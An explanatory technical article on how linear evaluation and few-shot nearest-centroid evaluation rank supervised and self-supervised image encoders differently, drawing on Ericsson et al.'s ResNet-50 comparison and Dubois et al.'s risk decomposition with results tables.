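# Why linear evaluation and few-shot evaluation can rank supervised and self-supervised representations differently

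## How pretrained image features are trained and tested

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a fixed-length list of numbers, called the picture's features or representation. Researchers train the encoder once on a large collection of pictures (pretraining) and then reuse it on downstream tasks, such as telling car models apart or recognising a diseased leaf, for which labelled pictures are scarcer. Pretraining is supervised if it uses human labels and self-supervised if it does not.

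Comparing supervised and self-supervised features requires a protocol that fixes how many labels the downstream task supplies, which classifier is used on the features, and which parts of the encoder may change. The best-known protocol is linear evaluation, also called linear probing, which fits a linear classifier to the features of a frozen encoder, usually with all the labels in the downstream dataset. Few-shot evaluation averages results over many small random tasks with a few labels each. The two protocols can rank the same encoders differently.

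### Training with labels and without

*How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales, 2020) compares fourteen ResNet-50 encoders. A ResNet-50 is a convolutional network with 23.5 million weights that outputs 2,048 numbers per image. All fourteen were trained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, which are sorted into 1,000 classes, but only one used the class labels.

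To train with labels, researchers put a temporary layer on top of the encoder that converts the features into 1,000 scores, one per class. Write $s_k(x)$ for the score of class $k$ on image $x$, and $y_i$ for the true class of image $x_i$. Training then lowers the cross-entropy loss over the $n$ images:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\exp(s_{y_i}(x_i))}{\sum_{k=1}^{1000}\exp(s_k(x_i))}$$

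The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. An image whose correct label gets probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, and one whose correct label gets 0.1 adds about 2.3. After training, researchers discard the temporary layer and keep the 2,048 numbers it took as input.

Self-supervised methods derive their training targets from the images themselves. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (Marks, Knott and colleagues, 2024) sorts these methods into contrastive, clustering, self-distillation and generative. For images, the main generative method is masked reconstruction.

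- Contrastive methods, such as SimCLR and MoCo, make two altered copies of each image by cropping, recolouring or blurring it, then push the features of the two copies together and the features of different images apart.
- Clustering methods, such as DeepCluster and SwAV, group images whose current features are similar and use the groups as stand-in labels.
- Self-distillation methods, such as BYOL and DINO, pass two altered copies through two versions of the network and train one version to predict the output of the other, whose weights are usually a slow-moving average of the first one's.
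- Masked reconstruction hides part of an image and trains the network to fill it in.

The boundaries between these families are loose. Ericsson and colleagues classify BYOL as a contrastive method, while Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning*, group it with self-distillation. Some recent encoders, such as DINOv2, combine self-distillation with masking. In the families that compare altered copies, the choice of alterations matters a good deal, because features trained to match between a photograph and its recoloured copy are likely to carry less information about colour.

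*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) pretrains a vision transformer by masked reconstruction. The transformer cuts an image into square patches and computes a separate feature vector for each. A 224-pixel image in 16-pixel patches gives 196 patches. The method hides a random 75% of them, runs the transformer, called the encoder, on the remaining 49, and has a small second network, the decoder, predict the missing pixels. The loss is the mean squared error on the hidden patches only, and the decoder is discarded after pretraining. The encoder then gives 196 local descriptions of an image, and nothing in its training forced them into a single summary. This matters when an evaluation protocol expects one vector per image.

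### Protocols from least to most adaptation

Evaluation protocols differ in how much of the model the downstream labels can change. A running example is the Oxford-IIIT Pets dataset, which has 3,680 training images of 37 cat and dog breeds. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features for each image.

The least adaptable is the nearest-centroid classifier. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, built their method around it and trained the encoder itself on small few-shot tasks. Comparisons of pretrained encoders keep the classifier and skip that extra training. With $f(x)$ for the features of image $x$ and $S_k$ for the labelled images of class $k$, the rule is

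$$c_k=\frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i\in S_k} f(x_i),\qquad \hat{y}(x)=\arg\min_k \lVert f(x)-c_k\rVert^2$$

A nearest-centroid classifier averages the features of each class, then assigns a new image to the class with the closest average. On Pets, this gives 37 average vectors of 2,048 numbers each. The method needs no optimisation and has no settings to tune.

This is already a linear classifier, as Snell and colleagues show by expanding the square:

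$$-\lVert f(x)-c_k\rVert^2 = -f(x)^\top f(x) + 2c_k^\top f(x) - c_k^\top c_k$$

The first term on the right is the same for every class, so it cannot affect which class wins. The rest is a linear score with weights $w_k = 2c_k$ and offset $b_k = -c_k^\top c_k$. For example, if two classes have averages (2, 0) and (0, 1), and a new image has features (1, 1), its squared distances to the averages are 2 and 1, so the second class wins. Its linear scores are 0 and 1, so the second class wins again by the same margin. Nearest centroid and linear evaluation draw the same kind of flat boundary through feature space, but they differ in how they obtain the weights.

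A k-nearest-neighbours classifier fits no parameters. It stores the features of all 3,680 training images, finds the $k$ most similar to the new image (typically by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors) and takes a vote among their labels. A common refinement weights each vote by $\exp(\text{similarity}/T)$, where $T$ is an additional setting. Because the classifier keeps every labelled image, it can handle a breed whose photographs form two separate clumps, where a single average would fall between them and represent neither. Marks and colleagues note that features on different scales may need normalising first, since the largest ones otherwise dominate the comparison.

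Next comes linear evaluation proper, most often as L2-regularised logistic regression. The encoder stays frozen, and the labels determine a weight vector $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$ for each of the $C$ classes:

$$\min_{w,b}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\exp(w_{y_i}^\top f(x_i)+b_{y_i})}{\sum_{k=1}^{C}\exp(w_k^\top f(x_i)+b_k)}+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{C}\lVert w_k\rVert^2$$

The first part is the cross-entropy loss again, with $f$ fixed. The second part penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. On Pets the classifier has 37 × 2,049 = 75,813 numbers to fit from 3,680 images, about twenty per image, so without the penalty it could fit the training set perfectly in many ways and do badly on new images. The nearest-centroid rule stores almost as many numbers, but it computes each class's average from that class's images alone. Logistic regression sets all the weights jointly,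 so it can give little weight to a feature that varies a lot without helping to tell breeds apart.

The usual version of this test for transfer to other datasets comes from Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018). *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* fitted such classifiers on twelve datasets without altering the training images. Ericsson and colleagues reused eleven of the twelve, dropping a bird dataset because many of its images had vanished from the web. They tried 45 values of $\lambda$ between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{5}$, kept the one that did best on held-out validation images, and then refitted on the training and validation images together. When the test is ImageNet itself, with over a million images, researchers more often train the linear layer by stochastic gradient descent (many small corrective steps on batches of images) for about 100 passes over the data. Balestriero and colleagues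 say linear evaluation is popular because it takes little computation and because the classifier is weak, so the score depends mostly on the features. A small neural network can replace the linear layer, but it overfits easily and few papers report one.

All of this assumes one vector per image. With a vision transformer, someone has to make that vector out of the patches, either by averaging them or by taking the class token, an extra output that many transformers carry as a summary. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) argues that both choices can understate encoders whose pretraining worked on local patches, masked reconstruction above all. Its remedy is attentive probing, a frozen-encoder test with a learned pooling step. In the simplest form, with patch features $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and one fitted vector $q$,

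$$a_j=\frac{\exp(x_j^\top q)}{\sum_{m=1}^{N}\exp(x_m^\top q)},\qquad z=\sum_{j=1}^{N}a_j x_j$$

and a linear classifier then works on $z$. If $q$ is zero, every $a_j$ equals $1/N$ and the result is the plain average. Fitting $q$ along with the classifier lets the probe put more weight on patches that show the animal and less on the carpet. Larger versions fit several such vectors, plus a matrix that transforms the patch features before the sum.

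The label "frozen features" therefore covers several tests. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) reports results for the same encoders with a linear probe on averaged patches, a linear probe on the class token, and a probe with an attention step. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) uses a linear probe on averaged patches and an attentive probe in which a two-layer network computes the attention weights.

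Fine-tuning changes the encoder as well as the classifier. Partial fine-tuning freezes the early layers and continues training the last few blocks together with a new classifier. Full fine-tuning continues training everything, so for a ResNet-50, training on the downstream labels adjusts 23.5 million weights. Ericsson and colleagues ran 5,000 update steps per dataset and Kornblith and colleagues ran 20,000. Both teams searched for a good learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) for each dataset. Full fine-tuning takes far more compute than the other protocols, and it measures something different because the pretrained weights serve only as a starting point. Masked autoencoders, the standard example of this difference, score weakly under linear evaluation and strongly after fine-tuning.

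### What a few-shot episode is

Few-shot evaluation fixes the number of labels and repeats the test many times. An "N-way K-shot" episode is one small classification task with N classes and K labelled images per class. Ericsson and colleagues mainly use 5-way 20-shot episodes, so an episode on the Stanford Cars dataset has five classes of car and 20 labelled images of each.

1. Draw 5 of the 196 car models at random.
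2. Draw 20 images of each, 100 in all, and give the classifier their labels. This is the support set.
3. Draw 15 other images of each model, 75 in all, as the test images or query set.
4. Compute the 5 centroids from the support set, classify the 75 query images and record the share that come out right.

They did this 600 times per dataset and encoder, with fresh classes and images each time, for a total of 45,000 test predictions, and reported the mean accuracy with a 95% confidence interval. If accuracy has a standard deviation of ten points across episodes, the interval is about ±0.8 points, because its width shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes. The interval reflects only the random choice of classes and images, not how much the score would change if the same method were pretrained again.

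Random guessing is right 20% of the time in a 5-way episode and about 0.5% of the time in linear evaluation on all 196 car models, so the two tests can be compared only by how they rank the encoders, not by their accuracies. Five car models drawn at random also tend to look less alike than the most similar pairs among the 196.

Episodic evaluations can use different classifiers. In *Understanding Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning Based on Domain Similarity and Few-Shot Difficulty* (2022), Oh, Kim and colleagues also averaged over 600 episodes with 15 query images per class, but they trained a linear classifier on the frozen features in each episode, whereas Ericsson and colleagues computed centroids. "Few-shot" also has another use in the self-supervised literature. Marks and colleagues use "few-shot fine-tuning" to mean retraining the whole network on 1% or 10% of the available labels. On ImageNet,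 1% is about 13 images per class, across all 1,000 classes.

### The downstream datasets

Most comparisons use the same pool of datasets. In the table, the counts for Pets through DTD are the training set sizes that Kornblith and colleagues list. The counts in the last four rows come from Oh and colleagues and include all the images from which episodes are sampled. Images per class are averages.

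| Dataset | Classes are | Classes | Images | Images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | cat and dog breeds | 37 | 3,680 | 99 |
| Stanford Cars | car models | 196 | 8,144 | 42 |
| FGVC Aircraft | aircraft models | 100 | 6,667 | 67 |
| Oxford 102 Flowers | kinds of flower | 102 | 2,040 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | everyday objects and animals | 10 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | the same, more finely divided | 100 | 50,000 | 500 |
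| Food-101 | dishes | 101 | 75,750 | 750 |
| SUN397 | scenes | 397 | 19,850 | 50 |
| DTD | texture words, such as "banded" | 47 | 3,760 | 80 |
| CropDiseases | crop leaves, healthy or diseased | 38 | 43,456 | 1,144 |
| EuroSAT | land use, from satellites | 10 | 27,000 | 2,700 |
| ISIC | skin lesions | 7 | 10,015 | 1,431 |
| ChestX | findings in chest X-rays | 7 | 25,848 | 3,693 |

CropDiseases, EuroSAT, ISIC and ChestX form a benchmark for distant transfer. *Interpretable Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Rectified Target-Domain Local Alignment* (2026) still tests on all four. The benchmark's creators explain the usual order of distance from ordinary photographs, starting with the closest. CropDiseases has natural pictures of a very specialised subject. EuroSAT has colour images of natural scenes, but they are taken from straight above and so lack perspective. ISIC's close-ups of skin also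 lack perspective and no longer show scenes. ChestX is the furthest because its X-rays are also greyscale. Oh and colleagues measured distance from ImageNet with a pretrained network's features and got a slightly different order, with EuroSAT closer than CropDiseases. The averages in the table are least informative for ISIC, whose classes are extremely uneven in size.

The number of images per class that "all the labels" provides also varies widely from row to row. Linear evaluation on CIFAR-10 gives the classifier 5,000 images per class. On Flowers it gives 20, the same number as a 20-shot episode, but the classifier must choose among 102 flowers instead of five. Flowers has too few training images for these episodes, which need 35 images per class, so Ericsson and colleagues drew their episodes from the training, validation and test images combined.

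## One study in which the ranking reverses

The best-documented disagreement between the two protocols comes from a comparison that Ericsson and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2021. They tested thirteen self-supervised ResNet-50s and one supervised ResNet-50 on 40 downstream tasks. That count seems to include eleven datasets under linear evaluation, the same eleven under fine-tuning, fourteen few-shot datasets, two runs of object detection (drawing boxes around objects), and two tasks that need a prediction for every pixel.

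The self-supervised methods date from 2018 to 2020, so the scores are dated, but they are still useful because every test used the same fourteen sets of weights. When a model's rank changes between two tests that leave the encoder frozen, a change in its features cannot be the reason.

### Ten datasets under three protocols

Ten datasets appear in the linear, fine-tuned and few-shot results: Aircraft, Caltech-101, Cars, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, DTD, Flowers, Food-101, Pets and SUN397. The published averages for linear evaluation and fine-tuning also include Pascal VOC 2007, whose images can have several labels and so do not fit the few-shot test. The averages below exclude it so that each column covers the same ten datasets. They are for the supervised model and the six self-supervised models that did best in the few-shot test, with each model's rank among all fourteen in brackets.

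| Encoder | Linear evaluation | 5-way 20-shot, nearest centroid | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 72.8 (5th) | 88.4 (1st) | 84.6 (4th) |
| BYOL | 76.6 (3rd) | 85.3 (2nd) | 84.2 (5th) |
| DeepCluster-v2 | 78.4 (1st) | 84.6 (3rd) | 85.6 (1st) |
| SwAV | 77.4 (2nd) | 83.6 (4th) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| SimCLR-v2 | 74.4 (4th) | 83.0 (5th) | 80.8 (7th) |
| SimCLR-v1 | 71.8 (6th) | 81.4 (6th) | 83.2 (6th) |
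| SeLa-v2 (a clustering method) | 71.0 (9th) | 79.0 (7th) | 84.9 (3rd) |

The supervised model trails DeepCluster-v2 by 5.6 points in linear evaluation, but in the few-shot test it leads DeepCluster-v2 by 3.9 points and BYOL by 3.1. Most of the change in ranking comes from the supervised model moving ahead of four others. The self-supervised models keep roughly the same order, except that BYOL moves ahead of SwAV and DeepCluster-v2.

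Fine-tuning narrows the gaps at the top of the table. Only 1.5 points separate first place from fifth, and the supervised model, in fourth, could easily have placed third or fifth. Ericsson and colleagues write that DeepCluster-v2, SwAV and SimCLR-v2 all beat the supervised model after fine-tuning, but by their scores the third model ahead of it is SeLa-v2, and SimCLR-v2 is almost four points behind it.

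### Cars and Aircraft

Cars has the largest swing. In linear evaluation, the classifier got 44.9% of the test images right on the supervised features, 58.6% on DeepCluster-v2's and 56.4% on BYOL's. With 8,041 test images, the sampling error on each score is only about half a point, so the 13.7-point gap between the supervised features and DeepCluster-v2's is far too large to be chance.

In the few-shot test with 20 labelled images per class, the supervised features reached 82.7% accuracy. BYOL, the best self-supervised method in this test, reached 71.0%, and DeepCluster-v2, which ranked first under linear evaluation, reached 69.5%. The confidence intervals for the supervised and BYOL results were under one point. With five labelled images per class, the supervised lead over BYOL grew from 11.7 to 14.9 points.

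Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) excluded Stanford Cars from their benchmark in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* because it contains many mislabelled images and outliers. All fourteen encoders faced the same bad labels, but these may affect the two classifiers differently. The reversal remains without Cars, though. The supervised model is still fifth in linear evaluation, at 75.9 against 80.6 for DeepCluster-v2, and still first in the few-shot test, at 89.1 against 86.9 for BYOL.

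The ranking also reverses on Aircraft, which the 2026 benchmark keeps. The supervised model came sixth in linear evaluation, with 43.6% against DeepCluster-v2's 54.5%, but first in the few-shot test, with 68.9% against BYOL's 62.7%. It also came first after fine-tuning, with 83.5%, just ahead of SwAV.

On Aircraft, the few-shot classifier using MoCo-v2's features was right 39.6% of the time when choosing among five classes, while the linear classifier using the same features was right 41.8% of the time when choosing among a hundred. The linear classifier had about three times as many labels per class, but the gap still suggests that averaging each class's features, as the few-shot classifier does, leaves much of what MoCo-v2 has learned about aircraft unused.

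Ericsson and colleagues offered a different explanation for the supervised model's poor linear score on Aircraft. They slid a small mask across images and measured how much each network's features changed, to find which regions each network was sensitive to. On their example aircraft photograph, the supervised network responded mainly to the sky, while the self-supervised networks responded to the plane. They concluded that the supervised network misses the details that tell aircraft apart. This is hard to reconcile with the few-shot result, where the same frozen features gave the best Aircraft score of the fourteen networks. The supervised features evidently held much of the information the classifier needed.

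### Datasets far from ImageNet

The few-shot protocol does not favour supervised features everywhere. When Ericsson and colleagues ran the same test on the four distant datasets, the supervised model lost on all of them.

| Dataset | Supervised | Best self-supervised | Supervised rank of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CropDiseases | 93.1 | 96.6 (DeepCluster-v2) | 7th |
| EuroSAT | 88.4 | 92.0 (DeepCluster-v2) | 7th |
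| ISIC | 48.8 | 53.8 (MoCo-v1) | 9th |
| ChestX | 29.3 | 31.5 (DeepCluster-v2) | 11th |

Averaged over the four datasets, the supervised model came eleventh. Comparing it with the best of thirteen rivals is a little unfair, since one of the thirteen could come out ahead by luck. But DeepCluster-v2 alone beat it on all four datasets, and did so again when the episodes had five or 50 labelled images per class.

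The exact ranks on ChestX are not very informative, because every encoder is within twelve points of random guessing and the confidence intervals are about ±0.45. On ISIC the winner was MoCo-v1, one of the weakest models on ordinary photographs, and DeepCluster-v2 was only about a point ahead of the supervised model.

The classifier, the number of classes and the number of labels were the same as in the test where the supervised model did best. The subject matter differed, and so did its distance from the labels used in pretraining. Ericsson and colleagues ran no linear evaluation on these four datasets, so their results cannot show whether the two protocols would have disagreed there too.

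### How well ImageNet accuracy predicts the rest

A second question in the study was whether a model's ImageNet accuracy predicts how well it performs elsewhere. If it did, researchers could choose an encoder by ImageNet accuracy alone. For the self-supervised models, ImageNet accuracy means the linear evaluation score that each method's inventors reported.

Ericsson and colleagues did not correlate raw percentages. They first converted each accuracy $p$ to log-odds:

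$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 on this scale and going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70, which reflects how much harder the last errors are to remove. They averaged the log-odds over the datasets in each group and computed Pearson's $r$ against the log-odds of ImageNet accuracy. A value of 1 means that the models fall exactly on a rising line. Ericsson and colleagues report these values across the fourteen models:

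| Downstream test | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear evaluation, eleven datasets | 0.93 |
| Full fine-tuning, eleven datasets | 0.86 |
| Few-shot, ten nearer datasets | 0.83 |
| Object detection, encoder mostly frozen | 0.79 |
| Few-shot, four distant datasets | 0.61 |
| Surface orientation at each pixel | 0.43 |
| Object detection, fine-tuned | 0.33 |
| Object category at each pixel | 0.19 |

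Kornblith and colleagues had earlier compared sixteen supervised networks of different designs and found that ImageNet accuracy correlated with transfer accuracy at 0.99 for linear classifiers on frozen features and 0.96 for fine-tuning. Ericsson and colleagues held the design fixed, varied the pretraining method, and found a weaker correlation, especially on tasks unlike classification. PCL-v1, a clustering method, came last in linear evaluation but first at labelling the object category at each pixel, where the supervised model came second to last.

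These correlations do little to explain the reversal. The supervised model, which was trained on ImageNet's labels, has the highest ImageNet accuracy of the fourteen, 77.2%. Yet it ranks fifth in linear evaluation, where the correlation is 0.93, and first on the nearer few-shot datasets, where the correlation is lower, at 0.83.

The correlation depends mostly on the wide spread in the self-supervised models' ImageNet scores, which run from 59.5% to 75.3%. The four models below 62% also take the last four places in linear evaluation, so one misplaced model near the top hardly changes $r$. The correlation across many encoders can therefore be high even when the ranking is wrong for the particular pair someone wants to compare.

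### What newer models have changed

Two later studies, both led by Xu Luo, suggest that the gap in few-shot tests has narrowed or closed. *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested 36 supervised and 32 self-supervised encoders, all pretrained on ImageNet, with a nearest-centroid classifier on few-shot tasks. The best self-supervised encoder averaged more than 83%, higher than any supervised one, even though its ImageNet accuracy was only 77%. Because the encoders differ in design and size, this result is better evidence about the best available encoders than about the effect of labels when everything else is equal.

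The 2026 benchmark that dropped Cars gives each task two to fifteen classes and at most ten labelled images per class, and fine-tunes the whole encoder. Luo, Zhang and colleagues used it to test two supervised and three self-supervised encoders, all pretrained on the standard ImageNet set. The five averaged between 77.4% and 78.0%, with confidence intervals of ±1.1 points, so they are indistinguishable. A supervised ResNet-50, the type of network in the 2021 comparison, reached 68.9%. A version of DINOv2 pretrained without labels on 142 million images scored highest, at 85.3%.

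Among the ResNet-50s of 2020, supervised features beat self-supervised ones in few-shot tests on familiar subjects, but this may not hold for current encoders. The old scores are still well suited to studying the disagreement between linear and few-shot evaluation, because the models share an architecture and pretraining images.

### What separates the two protocols

In both frozen-feature tests, Ericsson and colleagues used the same features and the same image preparation, resizing each image and taking a central crop of 224 by 224 pixels. The change from fifth place to first must therefore come from what each test did with the features. The two procedures compare as follows on the ten shared datasets.

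| | Linear evaluation | 5-way 20-shot episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images per class | 20 to 5,000 | 20 |
| Classes to choose among | 10 to 397 | 5 |
| Labelled images in total | 2,040 to 75,750 | 100 |
| Classifier | logistic regression, all weights fitted together | nearest centroid |
| Tuning | 45 penalty strengths tried on validation images | none |
| Test images | one fixed test set | 75 new ones in each of 600 episodes |

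Every row changes between the two protocols, so the first row, which the usual terms "many-shot" and "few-shot" describe, may not explain the whole reversal. The table below sorts nine of the ten datasets by the number of labels per class in linear evaluation. It omits DTD, whose classes are textures and raise separate questions. The last two columns give the supervised model's lead, in percentage points, over the best self-supervised model on that dataset.

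| Dataset | Labels per class, linear | Supervised lead, linear | Supervised lead, 20-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 20 | −4.8 | −0.9 |
| Caltech-101 | 30 | −1.3 | +0.1 |
| Cars | 42 | −13.7 | +11.7 |
| SUN397 | 50 | −5.1 | 0.0 |
| Aircraft | 67 | −10.9 | +6.3 |
| Pets | 99 | +2.1 | +2.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | −5.7 | +2.4 |
| Food-101 | 750 | −8.5 | +1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | −2.6 | +3.2 |

The supervised model does not do relatively worse on linear evaluation as the number of labels per class increases, which it should if scarce labels were what helped it. Its two worst results come at 42 and 67 labels per class, and its only win, on Pets, comes at 99. The gaps are not strictly comparable, because a point is harder to gain at 94% accuracy than at 50%, but that would not hide a strong pattern across a 250-fold range of labels per class.

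Flowers is the most direct check because both protocols use 20 labels per class. The supervised model ranked eighth in linear evaluation and fourth in the few-shot test, and its deficit to the best self-supervised model shrank from 4.8 points to 0.9. This is partly a ceiling effect, since the leading encoders all score around 97% when they only have to distinguish five flower classes. Even so, the supervised model made 1.9 times as many errors as the best self-supervised model in linear evaluation and 1.4 times as many in the few-shot test, so its relative deficit still depends on the protocol.

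Seven datasets have enough images per class for 5-shot, 20-shot and 50-shot evaluation. On these, the supervised model's average lead over BYOL was 4.0 points with five labels per class, 2.9 with 20 and 2.7 with 50. More labels helped BYOL catch up, but slowly, and mostly before 20 per class. On Aircraft the lead did not shrink at all. The supervised model beat BYOL there by 6.3 points with 50 labels per class and five classes, but lost by 10.3 points in linear evaluation, which used 67 labels per class and a hundred classes. The 17 extra labels per class are unlikely to explain a swing of that size.

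That leaves the number of classes, the classifier and the tuning. The 2021 results can't separate their effects because all three always change together. Luo, Wu and colleagues fixed the task at five classes with five labelled images each, drawn from nine or ten varied datasets, and varied only the method that adapts the encoder to the task, from nearest centroids and logistic regression up to full fine-tuning. The order of the pretrained encoders barely changed. A supervised ResNet-50 stayed ahead of the ResNet-50 versions of MoCo-v2 and DINO under all eight methods tested, though its lead over DINO was often within the error bars. It scored 79.0% against DINO's 78.3% with nearest centroids, and 79.6% against 78.7% with logistic regression.

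Replacing the centroids with a fitted linear classifier is therefore not enough to reverse the ranking when the classifier is trained on only 25 labelled images. The linear test on Cars used 8,144 labelled images for training.

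## How the number of labels and the choice of classifier change the winner

The 2021 comparison mixed several causes together. Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, varied one of them, the number of labels, and kept the rest nearly constant. They fitted linear classifiers for the 1,000 ImageNet classes to the frozen features of 169 encoders, using training sets that ranged from three labelled images per class to the whole ImageNet training set, about 1,280 per class. Changing the number of labels was enough to change the ranking of the encoders.

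### Splitting a probe's error into four parts

A linear probe can fail because the network is too small for the task, because the features hold the information in a form that a linear classifier cannot use, because there are too few labels, or because the encoder works less well on images outside its pretraining set. Dubois and colleagues separate these causes by comparing the error rate $R$ in four settings, each more restricted than the one before:

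- $R_{\Phi,\mathcal{F}}$ is the lowest error that any encoder of a given architecture could reach with a linear classifier on top.
- $R_{A,\mathcal{F}}$ is the error of the best linear classifier on features from self-supervised training, with unlimited images and labels.
- $R_{A,S}$ is the error on the same features when the classifier has only a finite labelled set $S$ to learn from.
- $R_{U,S}$ is the error when the encoder, too, has only a finite set of images $U$ to learn from. This is the ordinary test error.

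Adding and subtracting the intermediate errors gives

$$R_{U,S}=\underbrace{R_{\Phi,\mathcal{F}}}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{R_{A,\mathcal{F}}-R_{\Phi,\mathcal{F}}}_{\text{usability}}+\underbrace{R_{A,S}-R_{A,\mathcal{F}}}_{\text{probe generalisation}}+\underbrace{R_{U,S}-R_{A,S}}_{\text{encoder generalisation}}$$

Each intermediate error appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so everything on the right cancels except $R_{U,S}$. The identity would hold for any four numbers, but it is informative here because each setting adds a handicap, so each difference should be positive on average and measures how much that handicap increases the error.

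Dubois and colleagues keep one trained copy of each encoder and vary the images they use to fit and test the classifier, because pretraining every encoder again on different data would take far too much compute.

| Quantity | Encoder | Images for fitting the classifier | Images for testing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R_{U,S}$ | self-supervised | training set | test set |
| $R_{A,S}$ | self-supervised | training set minus 50,000 images | those 50,000 images |
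| $R_{A,\mathcal{F}}$ | self-supervised | training set | the same training set |
| $R_{\Phi,\mathcal{F}}$ | supervised, same architecture | training set | the same training set |

The encoder was pretrained on the 50,000 images in the second row, but the classifier was not trained on them, so any rise in error from the third row to the second comes from the classifier. Neither was trained on the test images in the first row.

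One encoder is a ResNet-50 made four times as wide and pretrained with SwAV. Its four errors are 0.00%, 0.24%, 20.09% and 23.76%, so its components are 0.00, 0.24, 19.85 and 3.67 points. The classifier fits almost every image it is trained on but misclassifies about one in five of the images held back from it.

These estimates are biased because training error on a finite set understates the error that would remain with unlimited labels. The bias is especially strong with a wide encoder like this one, whose 8,192 features give the classifier about eight million weights to fit to 1.28 million images. Some of the measured probe generalisation error may therefore be usability error. The order of the steps is also a choice, but Dubois and colleagues got similar results when they swapped the two generalisation steps.

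### How two encoders can cross

More labels reduce the probe generalisation error but do not change the usability error. An encoder with low usability error and high probe generalisation error therefore tends to lose when labels are scarce and win when they are plentiful.

Least squares, the simplest way to fit a linear probe, shows how the number of features enters. Suppose the right answer for an image with features $z$ is $z^\top\beta$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $n$ labelled images are available to estimate the $d$ weights in $\beta$. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features, the estimate $\hat\beta$ misses $\beta$ by a random amount with covariance of about $\sigma^2\Sigma^{-1}/n$. The extra squared error on a new image is then

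$$\mathbb{E}\big[(z^\top(\hat\beta-\beta))^2\big]\approx\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Sigma\cdot\sigma^2\Sigma^{-1}/n\big)=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}$$

Every additional weight adds $\sigma^2/n$, whether or not the feature it multiplies is useful.

In this invented example, the error is $a+0.1\,d/n$, where $a$ is the error that would remain with unlimited labels. Encoder A has $a=0.30$ and $d=20$, and encoder B has $a=0.20$ and $d=220$.

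| Labelled images | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32% | 42% |
| 200 | 31% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 30.2% | 22.2% |

The crossing point is $0.1\,(d_B-d_A)/(a_A-a_B)=0.1\times 200/0.1=200$ labels. With the same two encoders, A would rank first on a benchmark with 100 labels and B would rank first on one with 1,000. The formula is only a rough guide when $d$ exceeds $n$, as it does for B at 100 labels, because least squares then has no unique solution and needs a penalty.

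### The 169 encoders

The wide SwAV network and a vision transformer pretrained by MSN, which matches a partly hidden image to a complete copy of it, swap ranks in this way. The first four rows below give points of error with all the labels, and the rest give accuracy in per cent.

| | SwAV, ResNet-50 (four times as wide) | MSN, ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Usability error | 0.24 | 4.54 |
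| Probe generalisation error | 19.85 | 12.60 |
| Encoder generalisation error | 3.67 | 7.96 |
| Accuracy, all labels | 76 | 74 |
| Accuracy, 1% of labels | 56 | 70 |
| Accuracy, five per class | 45 | 66 |
| Accuracy, three per class | 37 | 63 |

SwAV leads by two points with all the labels but trails by 26 points with three labels per class. The two encoders differ in architecture as well as training method, so this comparison shows that the number of labels can reverse a ranking, but not what caused each encoder's mix of errors.

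Across all 169 encoders, error falls with more labels far more slowly than the invented formula implies. Dubois and colleagues fitted this law, in which $\mathcal{E}$ stands for the four components and $N$ for the number of labels used to measure them:

$$R(n)\approx \mathcal{E}_{\text{app}}+\mathcal{E}_{\text{enc}}+(1-W)\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{use}}+\big(W\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{use}}+\mathcal{E}_{\text{probe}}\big)\left(\frac{N}{n}\right)^{\alpha}$$

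The fitted values are $\alpha=0.15$ and $W=0.51$. Using a tenth of the labels multiplies the last term by $10^{0.15}\approx1.4$, whereas a $1/n$ law would multiply it by ten. The value of $W$ means that about half of the measured usability error behaves as if it depended on the number of labels, so the two components are less distinct in practice than in their definitions.

With only two fitted parameters, the law explained 94% of the variance in accuracy in settings held out from the fit. It is less accurate for individual pairs of encoders. At three labels per class, it predicts errors of about 53% for SwAV and 48% for MSN, while the measured errors are 63% and 37%, so it correctly ranks MSN ahead but understates the gap. It predicts that their error curves cross near 150 labelled images per class, within the range of ordinary downstream datasets.

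Dubois and colleagues find the same pattern when they pick the best encoder in each of five categories. In every category, one encoder is most accurate with all the labels and a different one is most accurate with three labels per class. Each cell gives the encoder's accuracy on the test it won, followed by its accuracy on the other test.

| Category | Best with all labels | Best with three per class |
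|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DINO: 74.2, then 35.9 | MoCo-v3: 40.4, then 73.7 |
| Any convolutional network | SwAV, wide ResNet-50: 76.2, then 36.9 | VICRegL, ConvNeXt-B: 56.3, then 74.8 |
| ViT-S/16 | MUGS: 77.3, then 49.6 | MSN: 60.4, then 76.1 |
| Any vision transformer | MUGS, ViT-L/16: 80.9, then 68.5 | MSN, ViT-L/7: 69.8, then 79.9 |
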